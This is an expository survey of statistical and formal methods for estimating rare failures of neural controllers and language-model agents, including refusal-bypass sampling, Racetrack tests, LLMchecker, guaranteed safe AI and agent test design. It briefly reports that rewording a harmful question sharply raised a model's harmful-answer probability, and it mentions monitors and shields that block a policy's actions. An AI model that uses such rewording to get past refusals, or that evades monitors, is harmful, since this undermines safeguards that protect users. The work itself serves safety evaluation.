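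To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations so that it refused less often, then reweighted its answers. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison could not cover the rarest failures. At a probability of 10^-4, the 10,000 reference samples contain only one failure on average, and the comparison left out requests whose samples contained no failures. The method also depends on a language model to judge harm.

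Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied rarer events. They tested more than 300, with probabilities as low as 10^-9, and estimated reference probabilities independently. They adjusted the weights of a copy of the model to make the event more common, guided by a score that rises as the event becomes more likely. For one family of events rarer than 10^-7, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training the copy was included. On GPT-2, a small older model, 128 samples per estimate gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude for events this rare, so an estimate of one in 100 million could be wrong by a factor of ten.

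*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead explores unusual outputs by changing one output step by step. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with probabilities below about 10^-5, they found none.

Yang and colleagues' method assumes that the guiding score accounts for every important route to the event. They acknowledge that the weights in a sample cannot reveal routes that the sample missed. Long outputs are also difficult because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If every ratio were 1.01, the weight would be about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens, and an agent's run can be much longer.

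Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how the risk of an unwanted behaviour grows as a model receives more queries. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability p that it produces the behaviour, and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

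The main experiment used up to 1,000 test queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. Most of these probabilities were for one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation to measure than harmful answers in general. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The average absolute error was below 0.02, but that means little when the probabilities are so small. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

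The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Small changes to a query can greatly affect the probability of failure. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28 percent.

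## Checking learned controllers by simulation

Around 2020, researchers began applying statistical model checking to neural networks that act as controllers, such as those that steer a car or balance a robot. These networks learn by trial and error, so no engineer has written down the rules they follow. This makes them hard to analyse with traditional formal methods, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Sampling is easier because the tester only has to run the network and check what happens.

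### Why open choices leave the probability undefined

Engineers usually model a controller's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. The model does not specify which action to take.

For example, a delivery robot can start by crossing a narrow bridge or by taking a road to a gate, where it can push through or turn back.

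| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | bridge | goal (0.8) or ditch (0.2) |
| start | road | gate (1) |
| gate | push | goal (0.9) or damaged (0.1) |
| gate | turn back | start (1) |

Suppose the robot must reach the goal within 10 moves. Its probability of success depends on how it chooses its actions, so the table alone does not determine it. The probability is 0.8 if the robot always takes the bridge and 0.9 if it takes the road and always pushes at the gate. If it takes the road and always turns back, it never arrives. If it tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the bridge and the road, and always pushes at the gate, the probability is 0.85. Other ways of choosing give every other value between 0 and 0.9.

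An exact model checker can calculate the lowest and highest probabilities of an outcome from a full list of states. A sampling tool simulates individual runs, so it can't start until something chooses where the robot goes next.

A trained network can make them. Suppose it gives each available action a score, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. If the network scores the road at 2.7 and the bridge at 1.2, and pushing at 0.8 and turning back at 0.3, the robot always takes the road and pushes. Deleting the two unused rows of the table leaves a Markov chain, in which p has a single value, 0.9. A tester who did not know this value could estimate it as follows:

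1. Put the robot in its starting state.
2. Give the current state to the network and take the action with the highest score.
3. Draw the next state at random from the probabilities for that action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run has met or violated the requirement, then record the result.

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) gave this method its name. If the network chooses an unavailable action, such as pushing a gate where there is none, the researchers send the run to a dead end, from which it can never reach the goal.

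In *Statistical verification of learning-based cyber-physical systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) also applied statistical model checking to neural controllers to avoid state explosion.

### The Racetrack maps

Gros and colleagues tested their method on Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. A car starts at rest on a grid and has to reach the goal line without hitting a wall. At each step it can change its horizontal and vertical speed by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine actions. The road is slippery, so each action has a 20 percent chance of failing and leaving the car's velocity unchanged.

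The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Their 15 inputs described the car's position and velocity, its distance from the walls in eight directions, and the goal's location. The researchers trained them by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the total future reward of each action. The car earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost between 20 and 50 for crashing. These penalties were a compromise, because the cars learned to stand still or drive in circles when the penalties were larger and to crash quickly when they were smaller. A high average reward therefore did not guarantee a low probability of crashing.

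To measure safety directly, the researchers wrote requirements such as "not crashed until reaching the goal" in temporal logic. For each cell of the track, they estimated the probability that a car starting there at rest would succeed, to within 0.01 at 95 percent confidence. They then coloured the cells by these estimates to map where each network drove well.

On the smallest of three tracks, the probability of crashing was mostly below 0.1. On the other two, it was above 0.5 over large areas. The researchers then varied the training and the road conditions:

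- **Length of training.** Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average reward rose slightly. The later network also reached the goal more often overall, but from one area near the start of the track its probability of success fell below 0.25. A developer who kept the network with the highest average reward would have chosen this one.
- **Starting position.** On a ring-shaped track, one network always began its training episodes at the starting line. Its first successful run happened to take the bottom route, and further training reinforced that route. The network never learned to drive in the top part of the ring.
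- **Slipperiness.** The researchers raised the chance of a failed action from 20 to 50 percent and used an exact model checker to find the best possible result. The network came close to it only near the goal line. Without this comparison, they could not have known how much of the failure was due to the road, since even a perfect driver would sometimes crash.

The average reward hid the weak areas because it combined results from many starting positions. How much a weak area matters depends on where the car starts. A car that always starts at the line and takes the bottom route may never need to drive through the top of the ring. Up to one cell in twenty may have an estimate off by more than 0.01, but such errors could not plausibly produce a whole area below 0.25.

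The same group later divided each cell of one track into as many as 25 smaller ones, which produced a model with almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell barely changed, although each run took longer. The number of runs depended more on the quality of the network. Poor networks nearly always crashed and good ones nearly always succeeded, so both needed only a few runs, while half-trained networks needed the most. Stopping after so few runs relies on an adaptive stopping rule, which may not be sound. Testing every cell also took a lot of computation, and the whole study used 158,377 hours of processing time.

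### Testing agents without a formal model

The Racetrack method treats the network as a black box, but *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out that it still needs a formal, executable model of the task. MoGym, a toolbox built on the method, has the same limitation. Most environments in which AI researchers test agents are ordinary programs without such a model. Many share a standard interface, Gymnasium, which has two basic commands. "Reset" starts a new episode, and "step" carries out one action and returns the agent's next observation, its reward and whether the episode has ended.

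*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that works with any Gymnasium environment. The user writes each requirement as a short function that takes the record of a run and returns a number, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The tool runs the agent repeatedly, applies the function to each run and computes a confidence interval. The user can either set the width of the interval, so that the tool runs the agent until the interval is that narrow, or limit the time or number of runs and accept the resulting width. The default target is a relative error of 5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

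By default, it uses normal and Student's t intervals, which are unsound. Hartmanns also co-authored the paper by Budde and colleagues that documented the faults of these intervals. Gros and colleagues kept them as defaults because they are standard practice and need fewer runs, but recommend sound alternatives, such as Clopper-Pearson, for critical uses.

The researchers tried the tool on eight environments. In one, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting moving obstacles. It reached the goal in 49 percent of episodes and almost never collided with anything, but its episodes were long. They concluded that the agent often stood still until time ran out, which the average reward of 0.25 could not have shown on its own.

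The sound intervals again depended heavily on known limits. In the video game Breakout, 10,000 episodes gave an average score of 25.8, but the sound interval ran from 24.8 to 37.5 because a single game can score up to 864. For a driving task, the paper gives the limits on the total reward as −100 and 150, yet reports an average of 209. The task's rules allow up to 250, so the 150 may be a misprint. If the tool used 150 as the upper limit, the interval for that task is not guaranteed to be sound.

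Gros and colleagues also examined training curves, which researchers use to judge agents in many influential papers. These curves plot the average reward of recent training episodes. During training, an agent takes some actions at random to explore, and its weights keep changing. The curve therefore mixes results from many slightly different policies, none of which is exactly the one a developer would deploy.

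The researchers paused training at regular points and measured the current agent's performance in separate runs without exploration. The training curves mostly lay outside the 95 percent confidence intervals of these measurements. The curves and the measurements also peaked at different times. In two examples, Racetrack and a grid task, the agent at the peak of the training curve performed substantially worse than the best agent measured.

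The paper does not establish how common this problem is. The comparisons it shows come from only three environments. The researchers also looked for cases where the training curve was accurate enough and found rare examples, which they mention in a footnote. A developer who chooses the agent with the highest measured result should test it again on new runs, because the winner of many comparisons has probably been lucky.

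### Opponents and other open choices

A controller makes only its own choices. The model may leave others open, such as how another driver behaves or which of two programs a computer's scheduler runs first. Some tools, including PRISM and UPPAAL SMC, make these choices at random, giving each available action equal probability. The result then applies only to random behaviour. In Racetrack, a car that chose its actions this way would have a probability of less than 0.1 of reaching the goal from almost any cell, which is a poor estimate of how often a competent driver would reach it. Simulating a random opponent is an equally poor way to estimate how the controller would perform against an opponent who wants it to fail.

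Strategy sampling tries many strategies, also called policies, for making the open choices. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) represents each strategy by a 32-bit number. When a run reaches a state with k available actions, the tool feeds this number and the state into a hash function, which returns a scrambled but repeatable number. The remainder after dividing that number by k selects the action. The strategy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, and the tool does not have to store a table of choices. The tester draws many strategy numbers at random, estimates the probability of success under each, and keeps the best or worst.

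The best strategy found by sampling may be far from the best possible one. Suppose success requires the right choice between two actions in each of 20 states. Only one of about a million strategies works, so a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including it. If every sampled strategy fails, the tester still can't conclude that success is impossible. Sampling opponents has the same limitation. If one sampled opponent reduces the controller's success rate to 0.7, the guaranteed rate is no higher than 0.7, but an opponent outside the sample might reduce it further.

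Picking an extreme result also exaggerates it. If 1,000 strategies all have a true success rate of 0.9 and the tester runs each 100 times, at least one will probably succeed 98 times or more. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore use the first runs only to select promising strategies and then evaluate those on new runs. They also divide the permitted error among the strategies.

Their version handles several objectives at once. In one of their examples, a researcher wants as much recognition as possible for as little effort. The researcher can write nothing, post a paper online, or keep submitting it to a conference that accepts 20 percent of papers. Each option brings more recognition than the one before but takes more effort. The set of best trade-offs is called the Pareto front. Sampling can identify achievable trade-offs at a stated confidence level, but no finite sample can rule out better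 ones. Ruling them out would require knowing how likely a random strategy is to be optimal, which is essentially as hard to work out as the original problem.

D'Argenio and colleagues tested sampling on 40 problems, using fewer than 10,000 strategies per experiment. On a problem with about 2.7 billion states, sampling took 3 to 11 seconds, while exact model checking did not finish within an hour. On two small versions of the same problem, the sampled results were within 8 percent of the true front. On another problem, with only 36,000 states, the sampled results were off by a factor of 10 to 32 at the worst point, while the exact tool solved the problem in 21 seconds.

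Other algorithms, such as the one by Kueffner and colleagues, can bound how far their answer is from the true extreme, and related ones handle games against an opponent. But they have to store information about individual states, so they lose one of the main advantages of sampling.

### Trials on physical robots

Simulated controllers are unusually easy to test statistically. A simulator can produce thousands of runs quickly, and in Racetrack each call to the network took only 1 to 4 milliseconds. Whether a car has crashed or crossed the goal line is unambiguous. Training also stopped before the test, so every run used the same policy. *CORE-RL* (2026) took advantage of these conditions to test four trained agents in simulated safety tasks under many different settings. It used Clopper-Pearson intervals and divided the permitted error among the settings, so that all the results held simultaneously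 at 90 percent confidence.

Trials on physical robots are much slower than simulated ones because someone usually has to reset the scene after each attempt. Small samples are therefore common, and they leave a lot of uncertainty. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to set up training tasks for robots, ran ten trials per method and task. Even ten successes out of ten gave a 95 percent Wilson interval of 0.72 to 1.00. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95 percent coverage, would start at 0.69. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that 20 successes out of 20 still allow a true rate as low as 0.832. It estimates that distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per policy. That gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent chance of reporting one when none exists.

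*RoboLab* (2026) ran ten simulated episodes per task and warns that a single task's result could be off by about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near one half. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about individual tasks, which reduces the possible error to about 10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, also recommends about 100 physical trials for each reported rate.

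Some robotics researchers already run larger and more careful tests. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 physical and 200 simulated trials for each policy, task and condition. The team randomized the order, and the evaluators did not know which policy they were testing. By contrast, RoboArena, a comparison of robot policies across seven institutions, involved thousands of trials but reported no confidence intervals.

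*Memory Without Curation* (2026) reports results as the Toyota team does. It starts from a uniform prior, updates it as Zuliani and colleagues do, and plots the posterior distribution of each success rate. It also combines results across tasks, but notes that this treats outcomes from different tasks as interchangeable. The combined rate can therefore have a narrow interval even when the robot usually fails on one of the tasks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares policies with fewer trials by using a sequential test that also accepts more detailed measures than success or failure.

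Extra trials help less when they are similar. *Physical AI* warns that trials with the same equipment or operator may be correlated. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting objects instead of trials. By that count, a test in which a robot picks up five new objects 20 times each has a sample size of five, not 100.

### When the simulator differs from the world

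A simulator can supply any number of runs, but the error bound applies only to the simulated system. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a million runs will give a precise estimate of the wrong probability. Lighting, surface textures and the physics of contact can also differ, and learned policies can be sensitive to small differences.

Testing the controller under varied and difficult conditions before deployment is one way to reduce this problem. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built statistical model checking into training. They first trained a network to control the system from a small region of starting states, then tested it on new samples of starting states and disturbances. They used each failure as a training example and restarted the test. When a network passed,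 they enlarged the region and repeated the process.

A network passed if simulations showed with 99 percent confidence that it would break a safety limit or miss its performance target in at most 1 percent of scenarios. By the formula for clean records, this takes 459 runs without a failure. However, repeated tests weaken the guarantee unless the researchers divide the permitted chance of error among them. If 50 unsafe networks each had a 1 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly 40 percent.

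The two test systems were a four-rotor drone and a cart that balances a pole. The final networks passed, while networks trained by four standard methods broke safety limits in 2.6 to 54 percent of scenarios. All four methods had reached similar average rewards in training, so the reward again did not reflect large differences in safety.

Curcio and colleagues then tested their networks on physical machines, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. A network trained with simulated noise settled the cart in under 2 seconds, while a conventional controller with a mathematical safety proof usually took about 19. The conventional controller also failed to fly the drone through the fan's wind. Its proof relied on a simplified model that, like the simulation, differed from the real world.

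These physical tests were too few to confirm a failure rate below 1 percent. The cart, for example, started from only three distances. There is also evidence that passing in one simulator is not enough. Networks from the first stage of training had passed the statistical test for the small starting region, but one could not stabilise the cart in the deployment test, and neither of the two drone networks could complete its course in a more detailed simulator. The researchers conclude that a larger tested region is essential for deployment, but two systems are limited evidence for a general rule.

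Another approach uses physical trials to measure and correct the simulator's error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran some tests both on a real robot and in simulation, then added many tests in simulation only. Their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired tests

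If the average simulated score is 0.70 and the real robot scores 0.07 lower on average than its simulation in the paired tests, the corrected estimate is 0.63. The calculation also gives a valid confidence interval for the real average. Running more simulations makes the simulated average more precise, but a more precise correction requires more paired tests.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a robot arm to pick up a tomato, then tested it on other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 objects at a time, with five physical attempts per object, and gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. The physical tests alone gave a 90 percent confidence interval 0.187 wide on average. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced this to 0.16. Without the simulations, they would have needed about a third more physical tests to reach the same width.

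The benefit of simulation depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. In the tomato experiment, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With π0, a general-purpose robot model, it was 0.59, and simulation still reduced the number of physical tests needed by over 20 percent. When the researchers left out the most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. A team can estimate this correlation with a small set of paired tests before it invests in a large simulation.

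Badithela and colleagues note that simulators often rank policies in the same order as physical tests. That helps a developer choose between two policies, but both could still fail more often in reality than in simulation. The corrected estimate accounts for this difference if the simulated objects represent the same population as the real ones. In the experiments, the extra objects came from a public library of 3D models. The researchers removed those whose shape or category had no real counterpart, but this does not ensure that the two populations match.

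## What exact verification can show that sampling cannot

Exact verification can find failures that would not appear in any sample of practical size, and it can prove that a failure is impossible. But like simulation, it applies only to a model of the system.

### One chain, solved and sampled

Suppose the delivery robot always takes the road, and the gate now stands beside a river and sometimes jams. Each push has one of four results:

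| Result of a push | Probability |
|---|---|
| The robot gets through and reaches the goal | 0.6 |
| The gate jams and the robot pushes again | 0.3 |
| The robot is damaged | 0.0999 |
| The robot slides into the river | 0.0001 |

Let g be the probability that a robot at the gate eventually reaches the goal. It gets through at once with probability 0.6. With probability 0.3 it is back where it started, and its chance of success is still g:

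g = 0.6 + 0.3g

This gives g = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857. For the river, r = 0.0001 + 0.3r, so r is exactly 1 in 7,000. An exact model checker sets up one such equation for each state and solves them together. The requirement needs no time limit, because the equations allow for any number of jams.

A tester who simulates 1,000 runs will see about 857 successes, which gives a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval from about 0.83 to 0.88. That is precise enough for many decisions. But there is an 87 percent chance that none of the 1,000 runs ends in the river. The tester could then say only that the probability of ending in the river is below about 0.003, a bound 21 times the true value. The tester would need about 21,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a run end in the river at least once.

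The exact checker finds the river immediately because it follows every entry in the table, however improbable. If no entry led to the river, it would return a probability of exactly zero, which no finite sample can establish. It would also return zero if the engineer had forgotten to include the river, and only trials with the physical robot could reveal that mistake.

### Building only the states a policy reaches

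Most tasks have too many states for anyone to write out such a table by hand. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, generate it automatically and include only the states that a trained network can reach:

1. Begin at the starting state and query the network for the probability of each action.
2. Ignore actions with probability zero, and add every state to which the others can lead.
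3. Repeat this for each new state until there are no more.
4. Combine the network's probabilities with those of the environment. If the network chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2, this route contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving to B.
5. Give the resulting Markov chain to Storm, an exact model checker.

Like deep statistical model checking, this method treats the network as a black box, so it works with networks of any size, but the number of states and transitions limits it. Gross and Spieker's two largest examples were a wall-climbing game with 40,960 states and an obstacle-avoidance task, with moving obstacles, that had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions. Each took about 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the chain.

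In the climbing game, the player must avoid falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 when Gross and Spieker followed only the network's most probable action in each state, and 1 when they included all its possible actions. The second result may be less alarming than it looks, because the requirement had no time limit. If every step carries a small risk and the climb never ends, a collision is eventually certain, even if it takes millions of steps.

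The method needs a complete model of the task with a finite number of states and actions, and a memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. Manganaris and colleagues call it "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases" to assume that such a model can be faithful to a robot's environment.

### Upper bounds for continuous systems

A car's speed can take infinitely many values, so no tool can check its states one by one. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) group similar states into regions. For each region, they calculate the lowest and highest probability that the network chooses each action. If the network brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.97 throughout a region, the checker assumes the worst value in that range. The checker also replaces the exact set of possible next states with a simple shape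 that contains all of them.

These simplifications can make the computed probability of failure too high but never too low, so it is an upper bound for every starting state under consideration. Sampling random starting states would give only an average over them.

The bound can be far too high, however. In one test, a network with two layers of 64 neurons controlled a car's speed to avoid hitting the car in front. The bound on the probability of a collision within seven steps ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape of the regions and how finely the tool divided them. Every bound is valid, so the true probability is at most 0.031, and the bound of 0.62 mainly reflects coarse regions. In another test, a network had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The bound on the probability of failure was 0.63 with rectangular regions but 0 with octagonal ones, which proves that the network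 cannot fail in that time.

With a three-hour time limit, Bacci and Parker could typically check no more than 6 to 20 steps, depending on the task, and their largest model had about 24,000 regions. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many tools still handle only small or medium-sized networks with a simple layered structure. Work on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, has only begun.

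### Language models that choose one action at a time

A language model can also serve as the policy that Storm checks. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state in a prompt, ask the model for an action, and convert its answer into a move. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. They test five small open models on three tasks.

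In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a slippery four-by-four grid to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. Four of the models fell in with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a network trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of exactly zero. The proof of safety is correct, but Mistral avoided the holes only because it could reach just four squares, and it could never get to the frisbee, which is at least six moves from the start. The reported numbers of states and transitions match what they would be if Mistral always answered "up" and slid back and forth along the top edge forever.

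The largest model the researchers checked, for a stock-trading task, had 691 states and took 11 minutes. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, needed over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and exceeded the five-hour limit on the trading task.

Each result is the exact probability of failure for one language model, with one prompt wording and a fixed seed, in a task whose rules someone has written down. The result also depends on the program that reads the model's answers, which uses a default action if it cannot find a valid answer. In a taxi task, DeepSeek-R1 passed although two of its answers were invalid.

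The fixed seed excludes random word choice, which can cause rare failures in normal use. The method also excludes memory, but the refund agent has to know whether it has already checked the customer. Putting the whole conversation into the prompt would provide that memory but bring back the state explosion.

### Text restricted to the most probable tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps the random choice of words but restricts it. Its tool, LLMchecker, builds a tree of possible continuations from a prompt. At each step it keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold α, or until it has k tokens. All other tokens lead to an end state that the tool does not explore further. Storm then calculates the probability that the text acquires some property, such as a bias towards male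 words.

One test covered the five tokens following the prompt "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral-7B, the tree had about 255,000 states, and the probability of a bias towards male words was 0.0365. The calculation took over 13 hours.

This number is exact for the restricted process but only a lower bound for the language model. If the tokens kept at each step have a combined probability of 0.8, the tree covers 0.8^5, or 33 percent, of the probability after five tokens. The other 67 percent goes unexamined, or more if the limit of 15 tokens applies before the total reaches 0.8. Based on these settings alone, the true probability could be as low as 0.0365 or above 0.7.

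LLMchecker can therefore prove that a model behaves badly, but not that it behaves well. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, the restricted version of Gemma-7B produced a close match to the original text with a probability of 0.33, so the unrestricted model must do so at least as often. A probability of zero would not show that the unrestricted model never does so, because the match might occur only after one of the discarded tokens.

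Sampling would have answered the question about male words with less computation. The researchers could have drawn 9,701 random continuations, or about 48,500 tokens, and estimated the probability to within 0.01 at 95 percent confidence without excluding any tokens. The advantage of sampling grows with the length of the text. For a 300-token reply, exact verification would have to cover 2^300 continuations, or about 10^90, even if it kept only two tokens at each step.

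### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers still want proofs for the most dangerous systems, where even one failure could be unacceptable. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

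The world model has attracted the most criticism. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules from which to derive such proofs, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one type of proposal would require biological knowledge comparable to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

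One reply is that a world model can be vague as long as it errs on the side of caution, like Bacci and Parker's regions. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences from an approved list does not require modelling what other sequences do. But people still need biology to decide which sequences belong on the list. Caution also has a drawback, as the bound of 0.62 showed. If a model allows for almost anything, hardly any useful system will pass.

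The approach also requires someone to write down which effects are acceptable. The refund rule fits on one line, but "do no serious harm" has no agreed formula. Supporters can answer that a specification only has to exclude particular disasters, which is easier than defining good behaviour in general. But a system could meet such a specification by doing nothing, as Mistral did on the ice, so developers would need separate evidence that the system is useful, which sampling could provide.

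Finding the proof is also hard, since language models are vastly larger than the networks that Bacci and Parker verified. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, suggests a way around this in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group took a network that had learned to add and used an automated method to turn what it had learned into Python code. They then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and there may be no short program for a skill such as judging a customer's excuse.

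Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also argues that building only verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Tegmark would address this with a law banning artificial general intelligence that lacks provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, just as countries ban the sale of drugs without them. But drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials, which test a sample of patients, so this comparison supports statistical evidence as much as proof.

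Dalrymple and colleagues accept some guarantees weaker than a proof that the specification always holds. One is a proven bound on the probability of violating it. Another is a proof that the system will come closer to meeting the specification as it receives more data or computing power. A bound from sampling is weaker than a proven one because it has a small chance of being wrong.

Even a complete proof does not cover events that the world model excludes. Developers can add a run-time monitor, which checks the system during use and stops it when something goes wrong. Manganaris and colleagues note that monitors scale well but give weaker guarantees than verification before deployment. A monitor helps only if it detects the problem in time and the system can stop safely.

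Proof is much easier when a small program can block the AI system's harmful actions. The shop's payment program could refuse every refund unless the database already contains a successful identity check. A proof about that program would cover every conversation, whatever the customer writes and whichever language model the shop uses. Bacci and Parker mention a related technique called shielding, in which an override mechanism blocks a learned policy's bad decisions. The shop would still have to sample conversations to estimate how often the agent accepts an impostor or leaves a case unresolved. Chip designers already combine the two methods, proving small components correct and testing the whole chip with random simulations.

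### What cheaper proofs change

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics, and the systems have. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a post on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has verified this one. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI help.

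*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is reported to be 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

Lean checks all 17.4 million lines of such a proof, so people only have to make sure that the statement and its definitions mean what they should. For a famous conjecture, these are short and mathematicians agree on them. For the refund agent, the statement would have to include a world model that describes how customers write, lie and change their minds. Lean would accept a valid proof even if that model assumed that no customer impersonates another. Making proofs easier to produce reduces the verifier's work, but people still have to check the world model and the specification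 against reality.

Ordinary software stands to gain the most, because a program's code is already formal. A proof by reasoning can cover infinitely many runs without listing them, so it can avoid state explosion. Writing such proofs used to take scarce experts a long time. If AI systems can write them cheaply, even a small shop might afford a verified payment program.

A language model is also a formal object, since it consists of known numbers and operations. "No input makes this model reveal a card number" can therefore be a precise mathematical statement, but no prover can prove it if it is false. Standard sampling gives every token at least a tiny probability, so unless the developer excludes unlikely tokens, the model can produce any text, including any card number. The shop can then only require that a leak be very unlikely. Because that probability depends on what customers write,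 the proof needs a distribution of their messages, which must be either assumed or estimated by sampling real conversations.

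## Language-model agents as systems to sample

The error bounds in sampling hold only if the runs are independent draws from one distribution. Runs of the Racetrack networks easily met this condition because training had ended and the simulator started every run afresh. A language-model agent has more parts, including some that other companies control and can change during a test.

### Defining the system under test

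*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent by its prompt, its tools, its language model and the program that decides when to call them. The language model includes its version and sampling settings, such as temperature. The refund agent's behaviour also depends on its memory and the shop's order database. A change to any of these can change p, so the shop should record them all before the first run and keep them fixed until the last.

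| Source of trouble | Effect on the test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Notes kept between conversations | One wrong note can spoil many later runs | Restore the same saved memory before each run |
| A shared order database | A refund in one run changes the orders in the next | Give each run its own copy |
| Cached answers | The tally counts one answer several times | Turn off the cache |
| Tools that change | Early and late runs test different agents | Fix the tools' versions and save copies of outside data |
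| A model update | The tally mixes two models | Use a fixed, dated version, or start again after a change |

Bhardwaj also mentions that rate limits can slow some runs more than others, and recommends randomizing the order of the trials. Bhardwaj recommends varying the random seed and the temperature to counter caching. Varying the seed is harmless, but a different temperature changes the agent, so the shop should test the agent at the temperature it will use, such as 0.7.

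The bound still holds if the system varies, as long as it varies in the same way throughout the test. Suppose the supplier assigns each conversation at random to one of two model versions, always in the same proportions. The conversations are still independent draws from one distribution, and p is the average over the two versions. The bound fails if the supplier switches from one version to the other halfway through.

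If the live agent keeps its notes, wiping the memory before each run means testing a different agent. The shop could instead treat a whole working day as one run, start each run from the same saved memory, and record the share of that day's conversations that followed the rule. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so the methods for averages apply.

Ignoring the dependence between conversations on the same day can make an estimate look much more precise than it is. Suppose the agent's notes are sound on nine days out of ten, when p is 0.99, and faulty on the tenth, when p is 0.5, so that p averages 0.941. If the shop records 100 conversations on each of 50 days, the 5,000 conversations estimate this average about as precisely as 130 independent ones would.

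*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents, suggests a way to detect such dependence. If runs share a hidden condition that affects their chance of success, two runs both succeed more often than independent runs would. In the example, two conversations from the same day both pass with probability 0.907, compared with 0.941² ≈ 0.885 if they were independent. If the gap is large, the tester should not treat the runs as independent.

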